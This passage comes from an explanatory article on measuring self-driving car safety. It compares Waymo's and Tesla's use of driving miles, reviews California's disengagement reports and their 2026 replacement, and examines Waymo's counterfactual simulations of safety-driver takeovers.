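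Interventions also record only the failures that the safety driver notices. If the car passes a cyclist too closely and the driver does nothing, there is no takeover to learn from. Waymo addresses this with the Critic, a set of AI models that search driving logs for problems (*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, 2025).

The Critic also lets Waymo learn from driverless miles, in which nobody is aboard to take over. *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a third-party summary, says that the Critic flags poor driving by the driverless fleet and that better alternatives then become training data. Before the first driverless trip, however, only supervised miles are available.

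### A small expert fleet and a large customer fleet

Waymo built its system with trained safety drivers and a fairly small fleet that carries lidar, radar and cameras. Tesla relies mainly on cameras in cars that its customers own, and it has far more cars on far more roads. Waymo can tell its drivers where to drive, when to take over and what to record afterwards, and its lidar measures distances that Tesla's software has to infer from images. A Tesla owner may take over because of a dangerous mistake or just to park somewhere else, and the company has to work out which it was.

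Waymo's most detailed published study of training data, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), used 5.6 million miles that safety drivers had driven by hand. It excluded all partly or fully autonomous driving to ensure quality, so it used no supervised miles. At its pace in late April 2026, Tesla's fleet covered 5.6 million miles in under five hours.

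A car with good sensors also records how everyone around it drives. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles of other vehicles' driving improved their model about as much as two or three miles of a safety driver's own driving. The same Waymo cars recorded both kinds of mile, so recordings from elsewhere might be less useful.

Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion supervised miles by early May 2026, more than 3.7 billion of them in cities, Carscoops reports. They were driving 29 million miles a day, up from 14 million in January, according to Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026). In July, a Tesla investor put the pace at about 13.7 billion miles a year, or 37.5 million a day, according to Jin's *«Вояджер-1» почти за 50 лет пролетел расстояние, которое владельцы Tesla ежегодно проезжают* (2026). If the pace has stayed between 29 million and 37.5 million miles a day since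 May, the total was roughly 16 to 18 billion miles by early December.

The companies also disagree about what such totals mean. Musk set the threshold of 10 billion miles of training data in January 2026, after the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it was working on autonomous driving, because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity." CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes the post, in which Musk does not explain where the figure comes from. A reader commenting on Electrek pointed out that Musk had previously said 6 billion.

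Musk and Tesla have also presented billions of miles as proof of safety, which is a separate use from training. Musk said in 2016 that regulators would want to see billions of miles of data. Tesla has said that full autonomy depends on reliability far beyond that of human drivers, "as demonstrated by billions of miles of experience". Ten billion supervised miles might be enough to train a good driving system without proving that it is safe without supervision.

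Customers still had to supervise FSD after the threshold was reached. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), published in July, reports 1.48 million active FSD subscriptions and states that the system requires active supervision. Tesla was running cars without supervision only in its own robotaxi service.

Waymo puts less weight on total miles. Waymo (2023) argued that driving well is "not just about accumulating miles, but learning from each one". In *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), it said that a mile count is not a meaningful measure of progress without context. Waymo (2026) wrote that no company can find every unusual situation on the road, so it also trains and tests in simulation. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), a Waymo executive said that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

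Each company's position suits the fleet it has, so neither is a neutral guide to how much the miles matter.

### How performance improves with more data

Researchers have tried to measure this by training the same kind of model on larger and larger datasets. The results often fit a curve of the form

error = floor + *b* × (amount of data)^(−*c*).

The floor is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and *c* determines how fast the rest shrinks. If *c* is 0.4, doubling the data removes about a quarter of the error above the floor. The next doubling removes about a quarter of what is left above the floor, but requires twice as much new driving.

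*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, trained a simple camera-based model on datasets of between 16 and 8,192 hours. It measured the model's error as the distance between where the model predicted the car would be in three seconds and where the human driver actually went, and found a *c* of about 0.4. The study estimated that reducing this error by 1% from its level with the largest dataset would take about 4,000 more hours of driving. A 3% reduction would take 29,000 hours and a 5% reduction 273,000. On the fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7%.

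These estimates may be optimistic. When Naumann and colleagues fitted a curve to the smaller datasets, it predicted that about 4,800 hours would reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

At the average speed in the Nvidia study's data, 273,000 hours of driving is about 8 million miles, which Tesla's customers were covering in about seven hours in late April. If Tesla's software followed a similar curve, a shortage of ordinary miles would not be holding it back. The model's size was part of the limit in the Nvidia study, since a larger network needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match what the smaller one had achieved with 8,192.

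Better predictions also do not guarantee better driving. Naumann and colleagues tested their models on simulated highways with little traffic and measured how far each model drove before leaving the road. The distance rose to around one kilometre with 256 hours of training data and did not improve with more.

Baniodeh and colleagues had more encouraging results. The number of failures in simulation kept falling along a similar curve as they increased the computing power used for training and enlarged the model and dataset together. They found that ten times the computing power was best used on a model about four times as large and a dataset not quite three times as large. But they counted a scenario as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further, or much less far, than the human driver had. Their measure therefore depends partly on how closely the car matches a human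 driver, and it can improve without the car becoming much safer.

The type of model may explain some of the disagreement. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), a planner that outputs a single best path improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. A diffusion planner, which generates paths by gradually refining random noise, kept improving at a steady rate up to the largest dataset. Diminishing returns in one design therefore do not prove that the next will reach them at the same point. None of these studies measured crashes on real roads, so they cannot confirm or refute a threshold of 10 billion miles.

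### How slowly rare situations appear

One reason for diminishing returns is that most driving is easy. In the Nvidia dataset, 92% of the driving was keeping to a lane, and Baniodeh and colleagues also note that their data is mostly driving straight and other less interesting behaviour. After the first few thousand hours, another hour on a clear road adds almost nothing, because the useful data comes from situations that seldom occur.

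Suppose a situation comes up once in 10 million miles on average, perhaps a mattress sliding off a truck just as a motorcyclist overtakes. If encounters are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* million miles is 1 − e^(−*n*/10).

| Miles driven | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |

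If a situation arises on average once every 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 10 million miles has a 37% chance of never meeting it. One example may not be enough to train on, and collecting a hundred would take about a billion miles. Tesla's customers would drive that far in 34 days at their late April pace, while Waymo's driverless fleet would take about five years at its spring 2026 pace. This is the best argument for a very large fleet, and it supports Musk's point about the long tail. But Tesla gets the hundred examples only if its cars save the right moments, because uploading video of every mile would be impractical.

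The alternative is to simulate rare situations. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds, and says the company introduced a generative model for building them in February 2026. This works for situations that a person can think of or a model can generate, and that can be simulated realistically, but finding the others still takes driving.

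There are also many kinds of rare situation. If software fails in 1,000 of them, and each comes up once in 10 million miles, it will fail about once every 10,000 miles. On average, the fleet would encounter 632 of the 1,000 kinds in its first 10 million miles, 233 more in the next 10 million, and only 86 more in the 10 million after that.

If the developer fixes every failure it finds, about 50 kinds remain after 30 million miles, and the software fails once every 200,000 miles. That is twenty times better than at the start, but the developer finds fewer failures in each further stretch of driving. Some real situations are rarer than others, which makes the problem worse, because the common ones turn up first and the ones left are mostly the rarest.

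### Why a mile cannot both fix a version and test it

In the same example, suppose the developer drives 10 million miles, finds the 632 kinds of failure and fixes them all perfectly. It then replays those miles with the new version and gets no failures. But the 368 kinds of failure that didn't occur in those miles remain, so the new version would fail about 368 times in another 10 million miles.

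The replay gives a perfect score because the developer used the same miles to decide what to fix. It is still useful for checking that a fix works in the scene that prompted it and has not broken anything else in the recordings, but it provides little evidence about failures the developer has not yet seen. The original record is no better as a test, because it describes the software before the fixes, when it failed about 1,000 times in that distance.

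A neural network may pass a scene it has trained on because it has learned that particular scene, such as the layout of one junction, without learning how to handle similar ones. Researchers therefore keep some data out of training and use it for testing. Naumann and colleagues split their data by geography, so that no area appeared in both the training and test data. If they had split the recordings at random, the model could have been tested on a street it had trained on, recorded on a different drive.

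Even test data kept separate from the training data becomes less reliable with reuse. If a developer looks at which test scenes the software failed, changes the software and tests it again on the same scenes, the design starts to depend on those scenes. After enough rounds, a good score may mean only that the developer has fitted the software to the test. New miles avoid this problem, as long as the developer counts all of them and not just those that went well.

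A developer can use the same mile for both training and testing if it keeps track of software versions. A mile is a fair test of the version that drove it, because that version could not have trained on it. Once the recording is used for training, it is no longer a fair test of later versions. The same applies to driverless miles. Waymo can train its next release on last month's driverless trips, and the crash record from those trips remains valid evidence about last month's software. How far that evidence applies to the new release depends on how confident one is that the update did not make the software less safe.

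## Disengagement reports

Developers keep most of what they learn from takeovers to themselves. The main exception was California, where from 2014 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report their disengagements every year. Journalists and campaigners divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked companies by the result. In April 2026 the DMV dropped the requirement because it had decided that the count was a poor measure of safety.

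### What companies had to report

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, covered two kinds of disengagement in cars with a safety driver: switches out of autonomous mode because of a detected failure in the technology, and takeovers that the driver had to make at once to keep the car safe. A takeover to park somewhere else did not have to be reported. The rule also covered driverless test cars when somebody's safety required shutting the software off.

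Each report covered December through the following November. It listed every test vehicle's autonomous miles by month, along with the type of road, the cause of the disengagements in plain language, and who or what initiated them (the software, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger).

The reports left out a lot of driving. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they exclude driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation, driving with any system below Level 3, and driving under a deployment permit, which companies need for commercial service. Driving under deployment permits became the largest of these exclusions. The California State Assembly's hearing paper *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) puts Waymo's driving at 61.5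 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together logged only about 23 million test miles in the three reporting years to November 2025, so most of Waymo's miles cannot have been in the reports.

The test mileage also did not track how active the industry was. It fell from 9.1 million miles in the 2023 reports to 4.5 million a year later, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). It then rose to more than 9 million.

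### The published figures

The latest annual reports came out on 20 February 2026 and are probably the last. In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog calculated miles per disengagement for three companies. The 2020 figures below are from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, has since closed. None of these figures describes software now on the road.

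| Reporting year (to November) | Company | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Waymo | 29,945 |
| 2020 | Cruise | 28,520 |
| 2024 | Nuro | 2,044 |
| 2025 | Nuro | 646 |
| 2025 | Waymo | 19,234 |
| 2025 | Zoox | 60,682 |

Waymo's disengagement rate got about a third worse in five years, and by 2025 Zoox's was three times as good. Waymo's software probably did not get worse, since the company went from a small driverless service in Phoenix to more than a million passenger trips a month in California alone. A likelier explanation is that Waymo now uses safety drivers mainly where its cars are not yet ready to drive alone, such as new areas or new types of road. Once the software can handle a place, the miles there drop out of the supervised record, which leaves the harder ones.

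Chance does not explain Zoox's lead over Waymo. Zoox had 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles, which is consistent with a true average of about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. Waymo had 174 in 3.3 million miles, for a range of roughly 17,000 to 22,000. The ranges do not overlap, but the difference could come from the software, the streets or the instructions to the safety drivers.

Consumer Watchdog's headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention is another misreading of the figure, because 646 miles is the average distance between disengagements. If disengagements occur at random, about a third of the gaps between them would be longer than 700 miles. The California DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

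### Why the number is hard to interpret

Under the rule, each company judged which takeovers were necessary for safety. Chen and Shladover (2024) conclude in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that the requirement was too imprecise to produce uniform or complete reports. When the regulator abolished the rule, it wrote that companies had had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, although the rule's wording was much narrower.

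Judging by Waymo's own figures, a company's reported disengagement rate depends heavily on how it defines a disengagement. The Phoenix data that Schwall and colleagues published implied at least one disengagement of any kind about every 210 miles. In California, at around the same time, Waymo reported one every 29,945 miles. The places and dates differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Waymo's California reports left out more than 99% of takeovers. Most of those were surely routine. Still, if one company read the rule slightly more broadly and reported 2% of its takeovers while another reported 1%, the first would report twice as many disengagements per mile even with identical software.

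Where a company tests also affects the number. The Robot Report, a trade news site, points out that the figures are self-reported and contain little about the kind of driving, although a company on quiet roads will run into fewer problems than one in a busy city centre. A company could also do its hardest testing in another state, where California's rule did not apply, and bring the software to California once it worked.

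The safety drivers matter as much as the roads. As before, let *a* be the software's own crash rate and *c* the catch rate, so that safety drivers make necessary interventions at a rate of *ac*. If they also make unnecessary ones at a rate *u*, the disengagement rate is

*ac* + *u*.

Suppose the software would crash 10 times per million miles without intervention. Safety drivers prevent 95% of those crashes and also make 90 unnecessary interventions per million miles. That comes to 99.5 disengagements per million miles, or about one every 10,000 miles. The company then tells its drivers to wait a little longer before stepping in. Unnecessary interventions drop to 45, but the drivers are sometimes too late and prevent only 85% of the crashes. The company can now report one disengagement every 18,700 miles, although its software is as dangerous as before and its test cars crash 1.5 times per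 million miles instead of 0.5.

Although this example is invented, companies do have this incentive, and it discourages careful testing. A company that told its drivers to take over at the first doubt would make its tests safer but report a worse disengagement rate.

A count also gives every disengagement the same weight. In October 2021, a test car belonging to Pony.ai, another developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the California State Assembly paper, tiny rounding errors had caused the software to register, incorrectly, that it had lost track of the car's location. The software shut itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. An annual total would count this disengagement once, the same as a safety driver taking over a little early at a junction.

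### How many disengagements would have ended in a crash

Two published estimates seem to contradict each other. Schwall and colleagues used counterfactual simulation and found that more than 99.9% of Waymo's disengagements would not have led to contact. Chen and Shladover cite a study by Song and colleagues in which 68% of disengagements occurred in situations that would have led to an imminent collision.

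Most of the difference comes from the samples. Waymo started from every disengagement, however routine. According to Chen and Shladover, Song and colleagues examined the sequences of events that led up to crashes. A disengagement is in that sample because the car was already in trouble, so a routine takeover on a clear road would be left out. The outcomes differ too, since a situation that looks like an imminent collision may still end without contact if the software brakes in time or the other driver swerves.

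The share of California's reported disengagements that would have ended in a contact should fall between the two published percentages, and Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate. Its 29 simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix amount to one every 210,000 miles. If dangerous moments were about as common on Waymo's California routes, and if Waymo reported every one of them, about one in seven of its reported disengagements in 2020 would have ended in a contact. The share could therefore be under 0.1%, around 14% or 68% for much the same kind of driving, depending on which disengagements are counted. Neither published percentage can be applied to another company's count without knowing how that company chose what to include.

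### What the trend can predict

A developer might still learn something from how its own disengagement rate changes over time. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a 2019 paper using software reliability growth models, which engineers have long used for ordinary software. These models assume that a program contains faults, each of which causes failures at random. After each failure, developers try to fix the fault that caused it, so the gaps between failures tend to get longer. The models fit a curve to the past gaps and predict the next one.

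The study used 51 months of Waymo's California reports, with 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, the models predicted the median number of miles to the next. The reports gave only monthly totals, so Zhao and colleagues had to place each month's disengagements at random points within that month's mileage. They repeated the random placement to see whether it affected the results.

At first the models disagreed, with some consistently too optimistic and others too pessimistic. To measure this, the researchers compared each prediction with the actual gap before the next disengagement. If a model is well calibrated, the actual gap should be shorter than its predicted median about half the time, shorter than its lower quartile a quarter of the time, and so on. Most of the models failed this check. The researchers then used each model's past errors to correct its later predictions, which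 removed most of the bias in nearly all of them. After the correction, four of the five models they plotted roughly agreed. From the 400th disengagement onwards, those four were more accurate than the fifth, which was still too optimistic.

Their best estimate for the end of the period covered by the data was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If disengagements occur at random, the average distance between them is about 1.4 times the median, or roughly 10,000 to 11,500 miles per disengagement, the measure used in the table above.

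Developers can use such a forecast to plan testing. If a developer wants another hundred disengagements to study and expects one every 10,000 miles, it needs about a million miles of testing and can hire safety drivers accordingly. But Zhao and colleagues say that reading the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. Doing so is misleading and gives companies a reason to lower the rate rather than improve the car. A rate can fall because the software got better, because the safety drivers became less alert, or because a separate safety subsystem now handles different situations, and it is impossible to tell which from the trend alone.

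### What replaced the reports in 2026

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains why the department decided to end disengagement reporting. The department accepted companies' arguments that safety drivers often disengage the software for routine or discretionary reasons, and that other measures are more closely related to safety. Industry lobbied for the change, but independent researchers had been raising much the same objections for years.

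The new rules date from 28 April 2026. Their text, California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, requires monthly reports starting 120 days after the rules take effect. Companies testing with safety drivers must report each time a driver takes over in response to a "system failure", defined as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its share of the driving. They must report these takeovers even if their simulations predict that the failure would have been harmless.

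The new rule removes many routine takeovers, but it may also remove some important ones. If a car drifted towards a cyclist until the safety driver steered away, the old rule clearly covered the case, because safety required the takeover. Under the new rule, somebody has to decide whether software that misjudged a gap while every component was working has malfunctioned. The department may well intend to include such cases, since the definition extends to degraded performance and companies have to state a cause from a list that includes software issues and the actions of other road users. However, the wording still leaves room for companies to interpret it differently.

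Another new measure depends less on anyone's judgement. Companies must report hard braking by the software during tests, defined as deceleration of more than 5 metres per second squared that lasts at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. But this applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or more. Chen and Shladover note that most of San Francisco's roads are local streets with limits of 25 or lower, so hard braking on much of the city's network will go unreported.

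For driverless cars, companies must report immobilisations, in which a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives it, on the spot or remotely, or retrieves it. Immobilisations are the closest driverless counterpart to disengagements, but they exclude cases that remote staff resolve with advice alone. The California State Assembly paper states that companies must also report immobilisations, system failures and mileage under deployment permits. If so, California will collect data on commercial fleets, which its disengagement reports did not cover.

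### Interventions that Tesla owners report

California's reports have never included Tesla's supervised fleet, which is the largest. EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, reports that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. Miles driven by customers using FSD (Supervised) do not count because it is a Level 2 system.

Outsiders have therefore relied on owners who log their own drives. The tracker that Fortune described in July 2025 showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles. Waymo's figure of 19,234 miles is about 57 times as high, but the gap is hard to interpret because the two figures use different definitions. Counting only reportable takeovers instead of all takeovers changed Waymo's own figure by a factor of about 140. "Critical" is presumably closer to California's definition than to a count of all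 takeovers, so definitions are unlikely to account for the whole gap, though they could account for a large part of it.

The owners are also volunteers, so they are unlikely to be typical. Some are enthusiasts who want the system to do well, while others look for its weak points. Each decides which trips to record and what counts as critical. An owner who knows that the car mishandles a certain junction may switch the system off before reaching it, so the log omits both the failure and the miles where it would have occurred. Owners also can't log mistakes they don't notice. Some of these biases make the system look better and others make it look worse, and nobody can tell from the log which is strongest.

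Early disengagement rates for a new software version are based on small samples. If owners record about 29 critical disengagements in 10,000 miles, or one every 340 miles, the true average could be anywhere from about one every 240 miles to one every 500. A release that seems 40% better than the last may therefore be no better, particularly if early users drove it mostly on highways. A large change that persists over several releases is more convincing, provided that the same kinds of owners are still logging the same kinds of trips.

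### Where the measure works

Despite these faults, disengagements have the advantage of happening often. Kalra and Paddock's standard for a reasonably precise death rate requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The same number of disengagements takes about 1.8 million miles at Waymo's 2025 rate and 62,000 at Nuro's, a distance Nuro drove in under five months. A developer can therefore measure its disengagement rate precisely long before its first serious crash, while a safety driver is still there to prevent one.

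A poor disengagement rate is also more informative than a good one. If a thousand robotaxis each drove 150 miles a day, with one safety-related disengagement every 646 miles, the fleet would have about 230 disengagements a day. Without safety drivers, the software would have to resolve each situation itself, stop safely, or reach remote staff in time. Most might end harmlessly, but if even one in a hundred led to a crash, the fleet would crash more than twice a day. A company with this rate would need strong evidence that its safety drivers were overcautious before it removed them.

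At one disengagement every 60,000 miles, the same fleet would have two or three a day, and the count would no longer be much evidence of whether it is ready. Those few could all be trivial, or one a week could have been fatal had the safety driver not taken over, and the drivers may have missed other failures. Somebody has to examine the individual events to find out.

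## Simulating what would have happened without the safety driver

Waymo runs a counterfactual simulation of each disengagement, then adds up the results to estimate how often its cars would have hit something with nobody there to intervene. Schwall and colleagues describe the method in detail.

### From a takeover to a simulated contact

In the earlier example, the software starts slowing for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, and the safety driver takes over to keep up speed. If another vehicle is behind the Waymo, its driver doesn't slow down either, because the Waymo didn't.

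The simulation starts from the car's recorded position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Engineers feed the recorded sensor data to the driving software, which drives a simulated car for a few seconds. In this example, the simulated car slows a lot for the pedestrian before continuing.

In the simulation, engineers run the software version that was in the car when the safety driver took over. Waymo had used the 2019 takeovers to improve later versions, so testing those versions on the same takeovers would not be fair.

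They then compare the simulated car's path with the recorded paths of everyone nearby. If the simulated car and another road user would be in the same place at the same moment, they might have collided. Here the paths overlap because the recorded vehicle behind continues at full speed through the spot where the simulated car has slowed. That is unrealistic, since a driver who saw the car in front slowing would probably have slowed too.

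Where the simulated vehicle's path overlaps another road user's recorded path, engineers replace the recorded movement with a modelled human reaction. In Waymo's models, people react when events depart from what they expected, and they brake or swerve after a delay, within the limits of human ability. Waymo calibrated the models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, and it uses separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. If the modelled driver behind the Waymo brakes in time, the takeover counts as harmless. Otherwise, it counts as a simulated contact.

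Finally, engineers estimate how severe each contact would be from the speed and angle of impact and what the car hits. They use the severity classes in ISO 26262, an automotive safety standard, which run from S0 (injuries are unlikely) to S3 (critical injuries are possible). A contact is S1 if it has at least a 10% chance of causing a minor injury or worse. Waymo also separates out the S1 contacts that would set off an airbag in any vehicle involved.

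### What the simulations added to the record

Schwall and colleagues count 47 contacts in 6.1 million supervised miles and 65,000 driverless ones.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no airbag | 1 | 8 |
| S1, airbag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Twenty contacts actually happened. In two of them, the safety driver had taken over before impact, and the simulation indicated that the impact would otherwise have been moderately worse. Schwall and colleagues therefore list those two by their simulated outcomes.

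One of the 20 actual contacts involved a driverless car, so cars with safety drivers had 19. In the simulations, those cars would have had 27 more if the drivers had not intervened, for a total of 46. The supervised record therefore understated contacts by a factor of about 2.4, a ratio that Schwall and colleagues do not give but that follows from their counts. Even if every simulation was right, the counts are so small that chance alone leaves a range of roughly 1.8 to 3.5.

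The factor might be larger for serious contacts. Of the seven airbag-level contacts in supervised driving, five are simulated and two happened as listed. In the most severe, a car turned left across the Waymo's path at a traffic light. The simulated Waymo braked just before entering the intersection and slowed by 12 miles an hour before the impact, which was close to the S2 class. The absence of S2 and S3 contacts is weak evidence, because a fleet that averaged one such crash every two million miles would still have a 5% chance of having none in 6.1 million miles.

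The simulations also revealed a fault that did not appear in the crash record. In four of them, the Waymo was slowing to turn right where its lane was splitting in two or had just merged from two lanes, and a car tried to pass it on the right. Each time, the safety driver had taken over on the road, but in the simulation the software turned into the other car. This kind of manoeuvre alone produced one simulated collision every 1.5 million miles. A developer that looked only at real crashes would have removed its safety drivers without knowing about the fault.

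### How much depends on the modelled humans

If the Waymo and the vehicle behind it are both travelling at 35 miles an hour, 20 metres apart, and brake equally hard to a stop, the driver behind must react within about 1.3 seconds to avoid a collision. A model therefore predicts no contact if it assumes a reaction time of one second, and a crash if it assumes 1.5 seconds.

Reaction times vary between drivers, and the same driver reacts more slowly when looking at a phone. If one driver in five took longer than 1.3 seconds to react, ten takeovers like this would lead to two crashes on average, but a model that always reacts in one second would predict none. Schwall and colleagues used models like this, which give a single response to each situation, because they are simpler and more transparent. They suggest using probabilities as a possible improvement, and *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and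 Safety Readiness Determinations* reports that Waymo uses both approaches.

A badly chosen model can hide the danger. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes an experiment with one simulated car following another. At a chosen instant, the researchers copied the simulated world, made the leading car brake in the copy, and recorded whether the follower hit it. In a pilot run with the default settings of a standard car-following model, the follower never hit the leading car, because that model keeps very large gaps. The researchers had to vary the settings from timid to aggressive to reproduce the short gaps that real drivers leave. Waymo starts its simulations from recorded positions, so it doesn't have this problem, but modelled drivers who react too reliably would also hide danger.

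Some of Waymo's simulated contacts depend on a single assumption. In one, the Waymo stopped for a vehicle coming the wrong way in its lane late at night, and the vehicle hit it at 29 miles an hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react, but an alert driver might have stopped or steered around the Waymo. In another, a car swerved in front of the Waymo and braked hard for no apparent reason, and the two made contact at 1 mile an hour. Slightly stronger braking by the Waymo would have avoided the contact.

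To its credit, Waymo made an assumption about the wrong-way driver that counted against it. But its reaction models were proprietary, and outsiders could not check the tens of thousands of takeovers it judged harmless. Errors among those takeovers could matter more than errors among the prevented contacts. If half of the 27 prevented contacts were false alarms, the factor of 2.4 would fall to 1.7. Waymo's figures imply at least 29,000 takeovers, and if one in a thousand of those judged harmless would have ended in a contact, the factor would rise to about 4. Schwall and colleagues accept that the method can err in both directions, for instance if another driver would have been distracted at the critical moment.

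### Why Waymo simulates only a few seconds

Waymo trusts these simulations mainly because they are short. Everything up to the takeover really happened, including other road users' movements, so the models have to predict only the next few seconds. People's behavior is hard to predict over a long period, but in the first moments of an emergency a driver can do little except brake or swerve, and a few quantities such as reaction time and braking ability describe most of the possibilities. Waymo also brakes real cars on a closed course to check that the simulated car behaves the same way.

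*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* adds that the method is highly credible because the software was driving for the vast majority of the time. This argument is good for the miles but weaker for the contacts, since 27 of the 46 contacts come from the brief periods when the software wasn't driving.

The company also reruns entire old driving logs with new software. This lets it test a new version over far more miles than its cars could drive, and individual developers can run the tests themselves. But once the new version drives differently from the old one, the recordings no longer match the simulated drive. Simulating only the takeovers keeps that mismatch small.

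A short simulation can end before anything goes wrong. Suppose a safety driver doesn't trust the software at a certain junction and takes over 200 metres before it. At 35 miles an hour, the car needs about 13 seconds to get there. A simulation of a few seconds ends on a clear stretch of road, so the takeover counts as harmless even if the software would have crashed at the junction. A cautious safety driver can therefore keep a failure out of both the real and the simulated crash records. Neither Waymo's 46 contacts nor the factor of 2.4 includes such failures, and nobody can tell from the published data how many there were.

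The simulations also stop at the first impact, so they would miss the worst part of a crash in which a light knock pushed a car into oncoming traffic. Schwall and colleagues found that the first impact was at least as severe as any later one in 99% of police-reported collisions between vehicles on similar roads, but in 95% of fatal collisions. Leaving out later impacts therefore matters more for estimating deaths than for counting contacts.

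For severe crashes, Waymo relies more on staged emergencies. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* describes tests that compare the software with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is looking at the danger. The tests run entirely in simulation, using sensor data that is either simulated or recorded by Waymo on a test track or real roads. They can include dangers that never arose in 6.1 million miles, but they measure how well the software handles an emergency, not how often it will get into one.

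### Checking the forecasts against driverless miles

A forecast of driverless crashes should be easier to check once the cars are driverless, and the 2020 data allow a very small test. The 46 expected contacts amount to 7.5 per million miles, which predicts about half a contact in 65,000 driverless miles. The uncorrected supervised rate of 3.1 per million predicts 0.2. One contact occurred, which is compatible with either rate.

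The company's first million driverless miles allowed a larger comparison. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) compares the two datasets and explains how they differ, but does not use one to test the other. The driverless cars had 20 contacts, none with a reported injury. At the rate forecast from 2019, they would have had seven or eight contacts, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

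This doesn't prove that the simulations were too optimistic, because Waymo was by then running its service in California as well as Arizona, and the software had changed. The types of contact also differed. None of the 20 was related to an intersection, although about a third of the 46 expected contacts were angled collisions, which typically happen at intersections. Two or three such collisions would have been expected in a million miles, so their absence could be luck. Waymo may also have fixed the faults that the simulations exposed, in which case the forecast was useful because it led to fixes that made it out of date. Only a comparison that kept the software and the streets the same could distinguish between these explanations.

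Waymo still used this method in its safety decisions in 2025. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that the company uses to approve a software release. One is the predicted collision rate at each level of severity, based on both real and counterfactual collisions. Waymo compares this rate with a human benchmark, and data from after the release are then supposed to confirm the prediction. The paper gives no targets and doesn't report how accurate past predictions were. Waymo describes its crash data from 271.3 million driverless miles as "retrospective validation", but it uses those data to compare its cars with human drivers, not to check its own earlier forecasts.

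Other recent work has improved the models without testing the forecasts. Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model of how people avoid collisions that it developed with TU Delft. Its predecessor mainly predicted when an attentive person would react. ReD also models how a driver updates expectations about other road users and decides whether to brake, swerve or do both. Researchers can get the code for non-commercial use, which makes ReD much easier to scrutinise than the models of 2020. But ReD represents a careful and competent driver because it is meant as a standard for judging the software. The person driving behind a Waymo may be neither, and a simulation that used ReD to represent that person would miss crashes caused by inattention.

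*TeraSim* (2025) estimated from simulated traffic that the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, would crash about four times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The paper presents this result as validation of the simulator's ability to estimate crash rates, but validation would require comparing the estimate with the same software's crash rate on real roads.

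No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked takeover simulations against what the same software did after the safety drivers left. Waymo has enough data to do it. If its cars still had 7.5 contacts per million miles, the fleet would have had about 29 a week at its spring 2026 mileage, so a forecast for a single software release could be tested within weeks.

Waymo could also test the simulator on recordings from driverless cars, where the outcome is known because nobody in the car intervened. Engineers would cut each recording a few seconds before a crash or near miss, simulate the rest, and compare the result with what happened. This would measure how often the simulator predicts a harmless outcome when the car really crashed, which is the error that could most change the 2020 estimate.

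## How reliably safety drivers catch failures

Simulating takeovers can only cover the failures that a safety driver reacted to. To find out how often people don't react, researchers put them in a car or simulator that seems to drive itself well, then stage a failure.

### Drivers who watched and did nothing

The best-known experiments of this kind took place on a test track near Gothenburg, Sweden. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. A later analysis, *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), describes second by second what the 76 drivers in two of those experiments did.

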